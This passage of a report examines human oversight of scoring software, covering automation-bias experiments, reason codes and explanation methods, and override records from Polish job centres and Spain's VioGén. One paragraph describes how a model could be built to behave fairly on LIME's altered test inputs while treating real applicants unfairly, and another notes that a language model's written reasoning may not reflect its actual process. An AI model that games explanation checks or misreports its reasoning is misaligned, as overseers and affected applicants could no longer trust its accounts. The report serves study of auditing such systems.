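Green and Chen also asked participants how accurate they thought the model was. Each participant saw a different random set of defendants, so the model's accuracy varied from one participant to another. Participants' ratings had no significant relationship to how accurate the model had been for them, and those who were more confident in their own answers tended to do worse. The finding about the ratings reflects less badly on the participants because nobody told them what the defendants had gone on to do, but a caseworker who never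 learns what happened to his claimants is in the same position.

A second experiment tried different ways of presenting the model. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, gave 1,156 people the pretrial task and 732 people a similar task with loans from the online lender Lending Club, in which they estimated the risk of default. The average scores in the main conditions were:

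| Condition | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Profile and model's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, then the model's | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model's estimate, then the true outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering "30 per cent" every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

The last row is calculated from the outcomes in the sample and isn't one of the paper's results. Of the 300 defendants, 32.3 per cent broke the terms of release, and 26 per cent of the 300 loans went bad. Someone who answered "30 per cent" every time without reading a single profile would have beaten the average participant who saw the model's estimate. Much of what people learned from the model may have been the general level of risk rather than which defendants were riskier, and a reviewer who has learned only the general level can't tell a wrong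 output from a right one. Learning the general level could also explain why people who had to commit to an estimate before seeing the model's made better first estimates than people who never saw the model, and why most of that improvement on the loan task came straight after the first case.

Participants could not judge the model's accuracy in any condition, even when they saw the true outcome after each case. They relied on the model more where it was more accurate in only one of the ten combinations of task and presentation. In three of the pretrial conditions, they relied on it less where it was more accurate.

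### Differences by race

The first experiment also compared the model's influence on estimates for black and white defendants. When the model's estimate was lower than people's own, it shifted theirs about 60 per cent of the way towards it for both groups. When it was higher, it shifted theirs 68 per cent of the way for black defendants and 54 per cent for white defendants. Participants also gave a higher estimate than the model more often for black defendants (30 per cent of predictions) than for white defendants (22 per cent).

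Where the model pushed estimates up, it raised them by about 7.7 percentage points for black defendants and 6.4 for white defendants. This gap is small in absolute terms and would matter mainly for defendants near the line between release and detention.

A defendant's race affected how much the model's estimate raised participants' own estimates, but it didn't directly explain why participants went above the model's estimate. They did that when a defendant had prior arrests, convictions or missed court dates, all of which are more common among the black defendants in the data. The model's estimate already reflected those facts, so participants were counting them twice. Hiding a defendant's race from reviewers would not stop this.

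The second experiment found the same pattern, with a larger gap. When people saw the profile and a higher estimate from the model, they moved half of the way towards it for black defendants and 12 per cent of the way for white defendants. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) contrasts these results with an online experiment by Dressel and Farid, which did not find that race influenced people's predictions of reoffending.

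### From predictions to decisions

A judge deciding on pretrial release has to weigh the defendant's liberty against the risk, and a more accurate risk estimate doesn't determine how much weight to give each. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether seeing a risk score changes how people weigh risk as well as how they estimate it. They split 2,140 online participants between a pretrial release task and a task on government home improvement loans. Three-quarters made yes/no decisions, and the rest estimated risks.

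Separate groups estimated the risks and made the decisions, because asking people to estimate a risk would make them think about risk when they decided. The average estimate for each case, taken separately with and without the score, stood in for the risk that the decision-makers perceived. If the score only improved people's estimates, cases with the same perceived risk should have had the same chance of detention or refusal whether or not people had seen a score.

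In Green and Chen's experiments, seeing risk scores changed how people weighed risk in their decisions. On the pretrial task, people who saw scores reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent in simulations. On the loan task, people became more cautious at every level of risk, which cut government aid by 8.3 per cent. The method assumes that the decision-makers saw the risks much as a separate group who estimated them did, and nobody can check that directly.

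Tests with seeded errors wouldn't detect this kind of change. An agency could find that its caseworkers catch most wrong scores, yet still refuse more people than it did before adopting the software, even though nobody had decided to tighten the policy.

### Deference and prior beliefs

A good test of automation bias compares algorithmic advice with human advice. In two survey experiments with Dutch participants, researchers presented a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The researchers found no automation bias in the first experiment or when they repeated the test in the second.

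The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence did not differ significantly between advice from the algorithm and advice from the expert. If officials behave the same way, warning them about trusting computers would not address the problem. Researchers would need to repeat this survey experiment about teachers with officials and their own cases before anyone applied the result to a benefits office.

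Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. In another experiment, with 83 law students, the assessment lengthened the sentence for a high-risk defendant and shortened it for a low-risk one. Neither experiment shows whether the assessment changed people's estimates of the risk or the weight they gave it. The 2021 design was meant to distinguish between the two.

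In the teacher experiments, which found no automation bias, participants deferred to the algorithm no more than to a human expert, though this doesn't mean they ignored it. Spatola's experiments in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) found that human expertise still influences complex judgements more strongly than algorithmic expertise does. *Computer Says No* (2021), a literature review on algorithmic decision support, likewise finds that people often prefer a human's recommendation. But it also describes automation bias as an established effect, so the size of the bias probably depends a good deal on the task and on what else the reviewer can see.

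### Professionals choosing whom to hire and whom to fund

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. More than half of the participants often used decision-support software at work.

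The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure, so they had 528 members of the public add up sets of four numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for a job. The same people also played a trust game as a stand-in for a loan. Each received 100 tokens, worth €4.30, to invest in a project that returned 300, and then chose how many to give back to the lender.

The researchers built two kinds of recommender from these results. The "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left gender and nationality out.

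Each professional first stated which traits they valued in an applicant, and then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Of the professionals, 460 chose without software, 474 had the fair recommender and 477 had the generic one. The screen showed both applicants' traits, the grade the software gave each trait, and an overall grade. Human-resources staff earned more if the person they hired did more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower repaid more.

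The researchers also told participants which recommender they had, and told those with the generic version that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These participants still followed it as often as the other group followed the fair version, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

The overseers seem to have relied instead on their own preferences, which influenced their choices about as much with the software as without it. When asked beforehand, 51 per cent had preferred male applicants and 60 per cent German ones, although Italians tended to prefer Italians. The fair recommender reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. It gave nationality no weight, but overseers could still see the applicant's nationality on the screen and override the recommendation because of it. The EU Policy Lab, the team behind the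 study, first reported that overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice (2024), and later that they were equally likely to follow either recommender (2025). The two accounts are compatible if people gave both recommenders the same fairly small weight.

The payment scheme complicates the result because it rewarded participants for picking the best performer. By the researchers' figures, the generic recommender was more accurate (91.7 per cent against 84.5 per cent for lending), though both figures may be too high because there was no separate test data. A professional who followed the discriminatory advice therefore wasn't necessarily making a mistake by the only standard that affected his pay. Many employers and banks create a similar conflict between performance and fairness. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, people said they put their company's interests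 before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override recommendations.

The European Commission hoped the study would show whether overseers need to be restricted, because some have bad intentions, or helped, because most have good ones. The experiment gives some support to both ideas. Guidance might help the professionals who asked for it, but it would probably not stop someone who prefers German applicants from overriding a fair recommendation.

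### Tests of remedies

Green and Chen found that showing people the true outcome after each prediction made them less accurate. In the pretrial task, participants who received this feedback did no better than those who never saw the model. They matched the model's estimate in 42.9 per cent of first predictions, but in only about 26 per cent of later ones. After seeing that every case ended in a yes or no, they began to give estimates of 0 or 100 per cent.

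The scoring rule penalises that habit heavily, since a confident wrong answer scores zero. The habit might do much less harm when a caseworker can only pay or stop a claim, because moving an estimate from 20 per cent to 0 wouldn't change the decision. The result is therefore weak evidence against giving feedback in a benefits office.

In an experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter, feedback on past decisions improved people's performance and helped them recognise that an algorithm was biased, according to Walter's policy brief *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023). A simple explanation of the algorithm helped more of them spot the bias, but didn't improve their average decisions. Walter recommends feedback mainly for stable settings, where the algorithm, task, data and reviewer stay the same. Practice without feedback seems to help little. In *The Parliament Magazine*, researchers describe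 an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation.

In Green and Chen's second experiment, participants scored highest on both tasks when they decided before seeing the model's advice. Deciding first also reduced the racial gap in the model's upward influence from 38 percentage points to 7. But participants who decided first were no better at judging the model. In both tasks, the better it had performed, the less accurate they thought it was.

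The method also requires the reviewer to decide every case twice. A caseworker with two minutes per file might enter any first answer to get to the score. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested a variant in which people always predicted first, and the software then determined whether to show them its score. One version showed the score only when it was closer to the true outcome than the participant's prediction. No agency could use that version, because the true outcome isn't known when the decision is made, but researchers can use it as an ideal benchmark for practical versions.

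Making reviewers accountable to someone also appears to help. *Computer Says No* reports that people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly and use more information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) draws a similar conclusion from earlier work and suggests that accountability matters most for people in public view, such as elected judges. The benefit probably depends on whether reviewers have to answer for agreeing with the software as well as for overriding it.

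Less evidence supports warnings, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies on to some extent. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming a psychological bias in a statute. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals using the generic recommender were told that it might lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Because all of them received this warning, the experiment can't show whether they would have followed the recommender even more without it.

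Training is harder to assess, because these experiments mostly tested it indirectly. People who made their own estimates before seeing the model's got better at estimating, which suggests that this practice is a form of training. But estimating accurately is a different skill from noticing when the model is wrong. A lighter workload may help as much as a training course, because reviews of earlier research in both papers tie automation bias to the demands of the task. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* links it to complexity and time pressure, and *Computer Says No* links it to mental load.

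### Short tasks and long careers

Half of the participants in Green and Chen's first experiment finished in 12 minutes or less. They had little reason to take longer, because the average bonus was $1.54 and someone who answered "50 per cent" to all 25 questions without reading them would have earned $1.50. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, the average bonus was $2.31, and the same approach would have earned about $2.25. A careless caseworker has more to lose than these participants did, and a claimant can lose her income, so officials may well check more carefully.

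The information that participants received matters even more. The loan profiles in Green and Chen's experiments contained exactly the facts that the model used, and the pretrial profiles added only race and gender. Participants couldn't phone the defendant or discover that an income figure was out of date. They could improve on the model only by weighing the same facts better, which software is good at. This design can reveal bias in how people use a score, but it will undervalue a reviewer who has information the software lacks. The teacher experiments gave people other evidence, which may help explain why they found no automation bias.

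Green and Chen accept that lay participants can't stand in for experts, but give reasons to expect similar behaviour. Judges show many of the same cognitive and racial biases as other people, and talk of risk shifts the choices of even experienced financial professionals. There is also some evidence that experts use algorithmic forecasts less effectively than lay people do. However, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports preliminary data from a trial in a working court, where a risk score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

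A single session also can't show how years of mostly correct outputs affect a reviewer. Spatola's experiments on dependence on AI assistance are the most directly relevant. He found that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When a system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. His article gives no sample sizes, so it is hard to say how strong the effect was, but the direction is consistent with Bainbridge's argument about lost skill. If the effect continues to grow over months, a test of newly trained caseworkers would overstate how many errors the same people catch a year later.

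In the experiments by Green and Chen and by the Joint Research Centre, the software produced a number, a grade or a recommendation to choose one applicant. Banks and agencies still use such scores, so the experiments' age matters less than it would for tests of a chatbot. But a caseworker who checks a decision letter drafted by a language model has to find missing or invented facts in fluent prose, which is a different task. Error rates measured on risk scores are a poor guide to how often caseworkers would notice such errors.

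## Tests of explanations given to reviewers and applicants

A reviewer who sees only a score has little to check. If the screen also shows the reasons for the score, the reviewer may notice that one of them is wrong. An applicant may notice such an error in the reasons given in a refusal letter, since applicants usually know their own circumstances better than the reviewer does. These reasons help only if they match what the software did with the applicant's data and the person reading them can use them.

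### How software produces reasons

A scorecard is a formula that adds up points for facts about an applicant. Suppose a bank gives one point for each thousand of annual income, subtracts two for each percentage point of debt ratio (debts as a share of income), and gives three for each year of credit history. It approves anyone who scores −8 or more. An applicant with an income of 30,000, a debt ratio of 40 per cent and four years of history scores 30 − 80 + 12 = −38, so the bank refuses her. To find the reasons, its software compares her points on each factor with a baseline, such as the average applicant, and picks the factors where she is furthest below it. Lenders call the stock phrases for these factors reason codes.

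If the average applicant has an income of 36,000, a debt ratio of 35 per cent and six years of history, this applicant is 6 points behind on income, 10 on debt and 6 on history, so the main reason in her letter is debt.

Complex models don't add up separate points for each fact, so the software needs another way to divide the result among them. This is called feature attribution, and a common method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory. Start with the baseline applicant and replace her facts with the real applicant's, one at a time. The Shapley value of a fact is the average change in the score when that fact goes in, over every possible order of replacement:

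φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of facts, and the sum runs over every group S of facts that leaves out fact i. Each group contains |S| facts, and v(S) is the model's score when the facts in S take the applicant's values and the rest take baseline values.

The order in which facts are added makes no difference on the scorecard, so the Shapley values are again −6, −10 and −6. Order matters when facts interact, as when a model takes off 10 points only if an applicant has both a low income and a short history. Whichever fact is added second causes the whole drop, so each gets −5 on average, although correcting either one would restore all 10 points. With 20 facts there are more than a million groups to try, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

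*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, describes two other methods. LIME makes many small changes to the applicant's data and fits a simple formula to the model's answers. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. The refused applicant is 30 points short, so the bank would have approved her with any one of an income of 60,000, a debt ratio of 25 per cent or 14 years of history. An income of 40,000 with a debt ratio of 30 per cent would also have been enough. Which change is "smallest" depends on how the bank compares a thousand of income with a year of history, and she cannot build up history any faster.

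A language model can also write an explanation of why it recommended refusing an application. It generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not describe the computation that produced the recommendation.

### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender must notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It can't just say that she didn't meet its internal standards or reach the pass mark.

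*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, and it must give the real reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. Listing the key factors behind a credit bureau's score isn't enough, because the lender has to explain its own decision.

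A lender need not tell an applicant how or why a factor counted against her. It may list "length of residence" in its letter without adding that she hasn't lived at her address long enough. She can then check whether the lender has the right address history, but she may not know what would change the decision.

The commentary also covers refusals in which a person took part. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but an underwriter refuses her, the reasons must come from what the underwriter reviewed. If her score falls in a grey band and the underwriter refuses her after assessing her himself, the reasons must come from both stages. A bank therefore needs a record of what the underwriter reviewed. If he went along with a poor score and found a reason afterwards, the refusal letter would be inaccurate, but neither the applicant nor an inspector could easily tell.

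The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to newer models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the regulation's sample refusal forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* reports that they were among 67 documents the CFPB withdrew that day, and that the CFPB described the withdrawal as not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) has advised lawyers on how to keep using the documents in court.

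The regulation and its commentary remain in place, and the commentary makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. A lender still breaks the rule if it picks the nearest phrase from a sample form and that phrase doesn't describe what its model scored. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's interpretation of the duty for complex models, which makes it easier for a lender to dispute how the duty applies to them.

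The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. The core changes listed in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* don't include the notice duty, but one of them may make the notices less useful. Regulation B no longer supports claims against a neutral lending rule solely because it disadvantages a protected group more than others, so an applicant whose notice reveals such a rule can do less with that information under the regulation.

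From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that define financial services to include loan servicing and debt collection, as PYMNTS reported in *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

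### One refusal and two main reasons

The reasons in a letter depend on the baseline as well as the model. Here is the same refused applicant on the same scorecard, measured against three baselines:

| Baseline | Income (thousands), debt ratio (%), history (years) | Income | Debt ratio | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 36, 35, 6 | −6 | −10 | −6 |
| Average approved applicant | 45, 36, 10 | −15 | −8 | −18 |
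| Average applicant at the pass mark | 41, 38, 9 | −11 | −4 | −15 |

Her main problem is debt when she is compared with the average applicant, but it is her short credit history when she is compared with the average approved applicant, and debt then ranks last. Both letters would describe the same model accurately, because each explains her low score by comparing her with a different group.

The CFPB's commentary accepts a comparison with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, which leaves the choice between these questions open. On the invented figures in the table, the two accepted methods give different main reasons. The commentary doesn't name the average approved applicant as a baseline, so a lender could use that baseline only if the results were substantially similar to those of a named method.

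The choice of baseline matters to the applicant. If the letter gives only her short history, she may conclude that she has to wait years, although she would have qualified by cutting her debt ratio to 25 per cent. The bank could list all the factors if there were only three, but when there are 30 and the letter has room for four, the choice of baseline can determine which ones she is told about. The bank does not have to state in the letter which baseline it used.

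Colorado's data requirement avoids this difficulty because the list of data used doesn't depend on the baseline. If the bank recorded four years of credit history and she has 14, she can see the mistake. But the list doesn't show which entries affected the decision, and if it is long, she could overlook the one that did.

### Tests of whether the reasons match the model

Researchers can check an explanation of a scorecard against the scorecard's formula. For a complex model they usually have no correct explanation to check against, so one common test is to run several explanation methods on the same decision and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction,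 and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several datasets. One dataset had seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and another had 20 facts about each of 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, possibly because there were more facts to rank. It was also at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, a much simpler model.

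Some of their measures make the methods look more alike than they are. "Feature agreement" is the share of the top facts that two explanations have in common, and for the defendants the researchers compared the top five of seven facts. Two random selections of five would overlap by 71 per cent on average. The stricter measures, which also require the facts to appear in the same order, are more informative here.

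Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong. Two of the six are easy to calculate for the bank's scorecard. The "gradient" method measures how much the score moves when a fact changes by one unit, so it ranks credit history first, with 3 points a year. "Gradient times input" multiplies that change by the applicant's value for the fact, so it ranks debt first, with −80 points. Both calculations are correct, and the formula has no hidden parts. Krishna and colleagues found that these two methods disagreed strongly and consistently on the defendant data. So a bank that tells an applicant "the main reason" has chosen a definition of "main", even if its staff don't realise it.

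The researchers also showed about two dozen academics and industry practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they often chose the explanation produced by SHAP. In 86 per cent of responses about how to resolve the disagreement, they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know. A caseworker shown two conflicting explanations is unlikely to choose better than these specialists.

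*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. A bank would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the explanations are accurate, because two methods could agree as a result of the training and still both misdescribe the model.

A builder can also deliberately design a model so that these methods give misleading explanations. Krishna and colleagues cite Slack, Hilgard and colleagues' *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) among the work showing that the methods are open to attack and to "fair washing", or making an unfair model look fair. LIME tests a model on altered versions of an applicant, some of which may look unlike any real person. A builder who can tell them apart could have the model treat real applicants unfairly but give harmless answers to the altered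 versions, so that the explanation would describe only the harmless behaviour.

### Explanations from an opponent

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations can mislead even without deliberate deception. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging his own model, from adversarial ones, such as a refused applicant trying to show that the bank discriminated against her. The developer wants the most revealing explanation, but the bank has a reason to prefer one that the applicant can't contest, because she may use it against the bank. Many explanations of a complex model are defensible, so the bank can choose among them without anyone noticing.

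The scorecard example supports this argument, since even with a fully open formula the bank could choose between two honest main reasons. Bordt and colleagues add that an outside examiner can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision. They think examiners would usually do better to test the decisions directly, and that anyone unwilling to give the bank this discretion would have to forbid such models. Their reading of the law is partly out of date, because they wrote before lawmakers finished the AI Act and before the EU's highest court set its standard for explanations, but their argument about incentives doesn't depend on that reading.

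The conflict between banks' and applicants' interests may be overstated. A bank earns money from people who repay, so it has some reason to tell a promising applicant how to qualify next time. Counterfactual explanations are also easier to check than attributions. If a rejection letter says the applicant would have qualified with a debt ratio of 25 per cent, an examiner can run the same model with that figure and see whether the result is an approval. The examiner can't check whether debt "contributed" 10 points or 8 until the bank states its baseline and method. But a successful check of the counterfactual shows only that this change would have worked, and the bank may have left out an easier one.

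A benefits agency also combines cooperative and adversarial settings. Officially, a caseworker and his agency both want to find the software's mistakes, but the company that sold the software might lose the contract if they find many. If that company also designed the explanation on the caseworker's screen, the agency has reason to test the explanation before relying on it.

### Language models' stated reasoning

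Newer language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a caseworker could easily take this text for a record of how the model reached its recommendation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that the text does not necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion, even when it resembles human reasoning. They also cite a 2025 study in which researchers traced steps between a prompt and the answer inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. That method looks at the model's internal workings rather than at its written reasoning, but it gives only a partial picture, and an agency that buys access to a closed model couldn't apply it.

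An agency can still run a cruder test from outside. Suppose the model recommends stopping a payment and gives an out-of-date income figure as the only reason. The agency can correct only the income and ask again. If the model still recommends stopping the payment, the income can't have been the whole reason. The agency can also change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the claimant's nationality, and see whether the recommendation changes. Since a language model can give different answers to the same question, the agency would have to ask many times with each version of the file and compare how often the model recommends stopping the payment.

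Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't estimate how often a model's stated reasoning differs from its real process, and the rate would probably vary with the model and the task. Even without an estimate, the doubt is a problem for American lenders, because Regulation B requires them to give the reasons they actually used. A plausible letter breaks the rule if the lender can't connect it to the factors behind the refusal.

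### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

Even an accurate explanation can make review worse. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that supposedly interpretable models can leave people less able to detect and correct the model's mistakes, and a study by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists understood the standard explanation tools poorly and couldn't use them effectively to debug models. A benefits office can't assume that its caseworkers would understand or use explanations better than the data scientists did.

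Explanations also did little to improve decisions in the experiments that Walter and *The Parliament Magazine* describe. The Joint Research Centre's study can't show whether explanations help, because everyone with a recommender saw the software's grade for each trait, and there was no comparison group that had a recommender without the grades.

An explanation is more likely to expose an error in the input data than an error in how the model weighs it. If the explanation lists an income of 30,000 and the caseworker has a payslip for 45,000, he can see the mistake at once. If the income is right but the model gives it too much weight, he needs to know how much weight it deserves, which a list of contributions doesn't show. Experiments that give participants no payslips or other outside evidence may therefore miss the situation in which explanations help most.

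Researchers also need to count the correct outputs that reviewers overturn. In the earlier example of 10,000 recommendations, 585 errors remained after review. Suppose an explanation raises the share of the 500 wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects from 40 to 50 per cent, and the share of the 9,500 correct outputs that he overturns from 3 to 4 per cent. He now misses 250 errors and adds 380, so the total rises to 630. Researchers who counted only the errors he corrected would wrongly conclude that the explanation had improved his decisions overall.

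Explanations also take time to read. A reviewer who has two minutes for each file and spends 30 seconds on the explanation has a quarter less time for the documents. An agency could test whether explanations are worth that time by showing them for a random half of the cases, planting the same errors in both halves, and comparing how many errors the reviewer catches and how many correct outputs he overturns in each half.

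### Simpler models and the supervisors' compromise

A bank could use a model that people can follow from the start, such as a scorecard or a small decision tree, instead of explaining a complex one afterwards. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that methods such as LIME and SHAP can give explanations that don't match the model. This supports using simpler models, because applicants can then receive false reasons for their decisions. A simple explanation that matched the complex model for every applicant could itself be used as the model.

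The usual defence of complex models is that they predict better. A more accurate credit model could approve people who would repay but whom a scorecard refuses, and those people might well prefer a loan to a clear explanation of a refusal. How much accuracy a bank would give up by using a simpler model depends on its data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have questioned whether complex models always predict better. They suggest that supervisors could make developers justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on simpler ones in various scenarios. This seems sensible because it makes the bank measure the benefit it claims.

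Even the bank's scorecard, which is about as simple as a model can be, produced two main reasons for one refusal. But because the scorecard is so simple, the bank could print the whole points table in the letter and let the applicant work out the rest. A decision tree with hundreds of branches could also be inspected, but hardly anyone could follow it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once, and they expect supervisors' own staff to need more training.

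Their paper, which gives their own views and not those of the Bank for International Settlements, ends by proposing a compromise. Supervisors could require banks to use interpretable models for critical decisions, or at least sufficiently informative explanation methods, probably several at once because no single method is enough. They could also let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the explanation standard if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The bank would then have to accept safeguards such as frequent tests of whether the model gives stable answers, automatic cut-offs in extreme conditions, and human oversight.

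Human oversight is an awkward substitute for an explanation. An underwriter who can't tell why the model refused an applicant needs other evidence and enough time to reach his own view. A bank that relies on him to make up for an opaque model would therefore have to give him more time per case than it would with a scorecard, which would reduce the savings from automation.

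## Field studies and override records from systems in use

Agencies in Poland, Spain and the United States have given officials scoring software and the power to overrule it, and some have counted how often the officials did so. These officials were handling real cases under their normal workload, unlike the participants in most experiments. But the counts seldom show which overrides were right.

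Even so, an override rate sets a ceiling. Reviewers can't have corrected more wrong outputs than the total number of outputs they changed. So h, the share of wrong outputs they corrected, can be no higher than the override rate divided by e, the share of outputs that were wrong:

h ≤ override rate ÷ e

### Job-centre profiles in Poland

In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third were assigned to the third profile, and the job centres had nothing to offer most of them. Software calculated each profile from 24 answers. Eight came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview. The counsellor could then change the profile, but had to type a justification and saw a warning that the system recorded every change.

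Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites a 2015 labour ministry figure showing that counsellors altered the result in 0.58 per cent of all profilings. 49.3 per cent of counsellors had done so at least once. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts the rate of changes at just under one in 100. It reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less.

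At the ministry's rate, counsellors changed 58 of every 10,000 profiles. If the software got 5 per cent of profiles wrong, they corrected at most 58 of the 500 errors, or 11.6 per cent. They could have corrected at least half of the errors only if the software got no more than 116 profiles wrong, or about 1.2 per cent. An error rate that low is hard to believe, because the questionnaire's list of 22 obstacles to finding work included neither homelessness nor a criminal record.

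The count leaves out whatever counsellors did before the software calculated the profile. They chose how to phrase the questions, sometimes skipped one, and matched each answer to an option on the list. For a homeless man, one counsellor might tick "too much competition" and another "health restrictions". Some staff described making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever his score. A counsellor who enters answers with a result in mind doesn't need to override it, so the official rate understates counsellors' influence. They didn't necessarily use that influence to help the unemployed person, who never saw which answers the counsellor had ticked and couldn't appeal against the profile.

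*How Context Matters*, a more recent article on the same system, criticises earlier research for explaining over-reliance mainly by the limits of human thinking. It identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as four other kinds of influence on oversight. The Polish record supports this view, because a compulsory justification and a four-minute interview would discourage overrides even among counsellors with no automation bias.

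### Police and prison scores in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by her partner, police officers enter her answers to a series of questions into a program called VioGén. The program scores her risk from none to extreme, and the score guides how closely officers protect her. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases. Officials gave about the same figure ten years later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), which reprints a New York Times investigation.

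The share of errors that officers could have corrected has a much higher upper limit here than in Poland. If one score in ten was wrong, officers who changed 5 per cent of scores could have corrected anywhere from none to half of the errors. AlgorithmWatch describes officers as having the power to raise a score. If they can't lower it, they can't correct a score that is too high. This may be a sensible design, because a needless increase wastes police time, while a missed one can lead to a death.

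According to an extract in the AI Incident Database, an external audit by Eticas (2024) concluded that VioGén was in practice an automated system with minimal and inconsistent human oversight. Its evidence was that officers raised the risk rating in only 5 per cent of cases, and did so less often when they felt overworked. The 5 per cent figure can't support that conclusion without knowing how often the software was wrong. The drop under heavy workloads is better evidence, since there is no obvious reason for the software to make fewer mistakes when officers are busy. Spain's interior ministry dismissed the audit because it relied on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk evaluations since 2007. This is a fair criticism of the sample, but the ministry had also refused to let Eticas examine its databases.

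The ministry's outcome figures don't show the error rate either. About 8 per cent of women with a negligible-risk score and 14 per cent of those with a low-risk score later reported further harm. Some of these scores may have been accurate, because some women at low risk will still be harmed. Women with high scores get more protection, which may prevent the predicted violence and make a correct score look too high.

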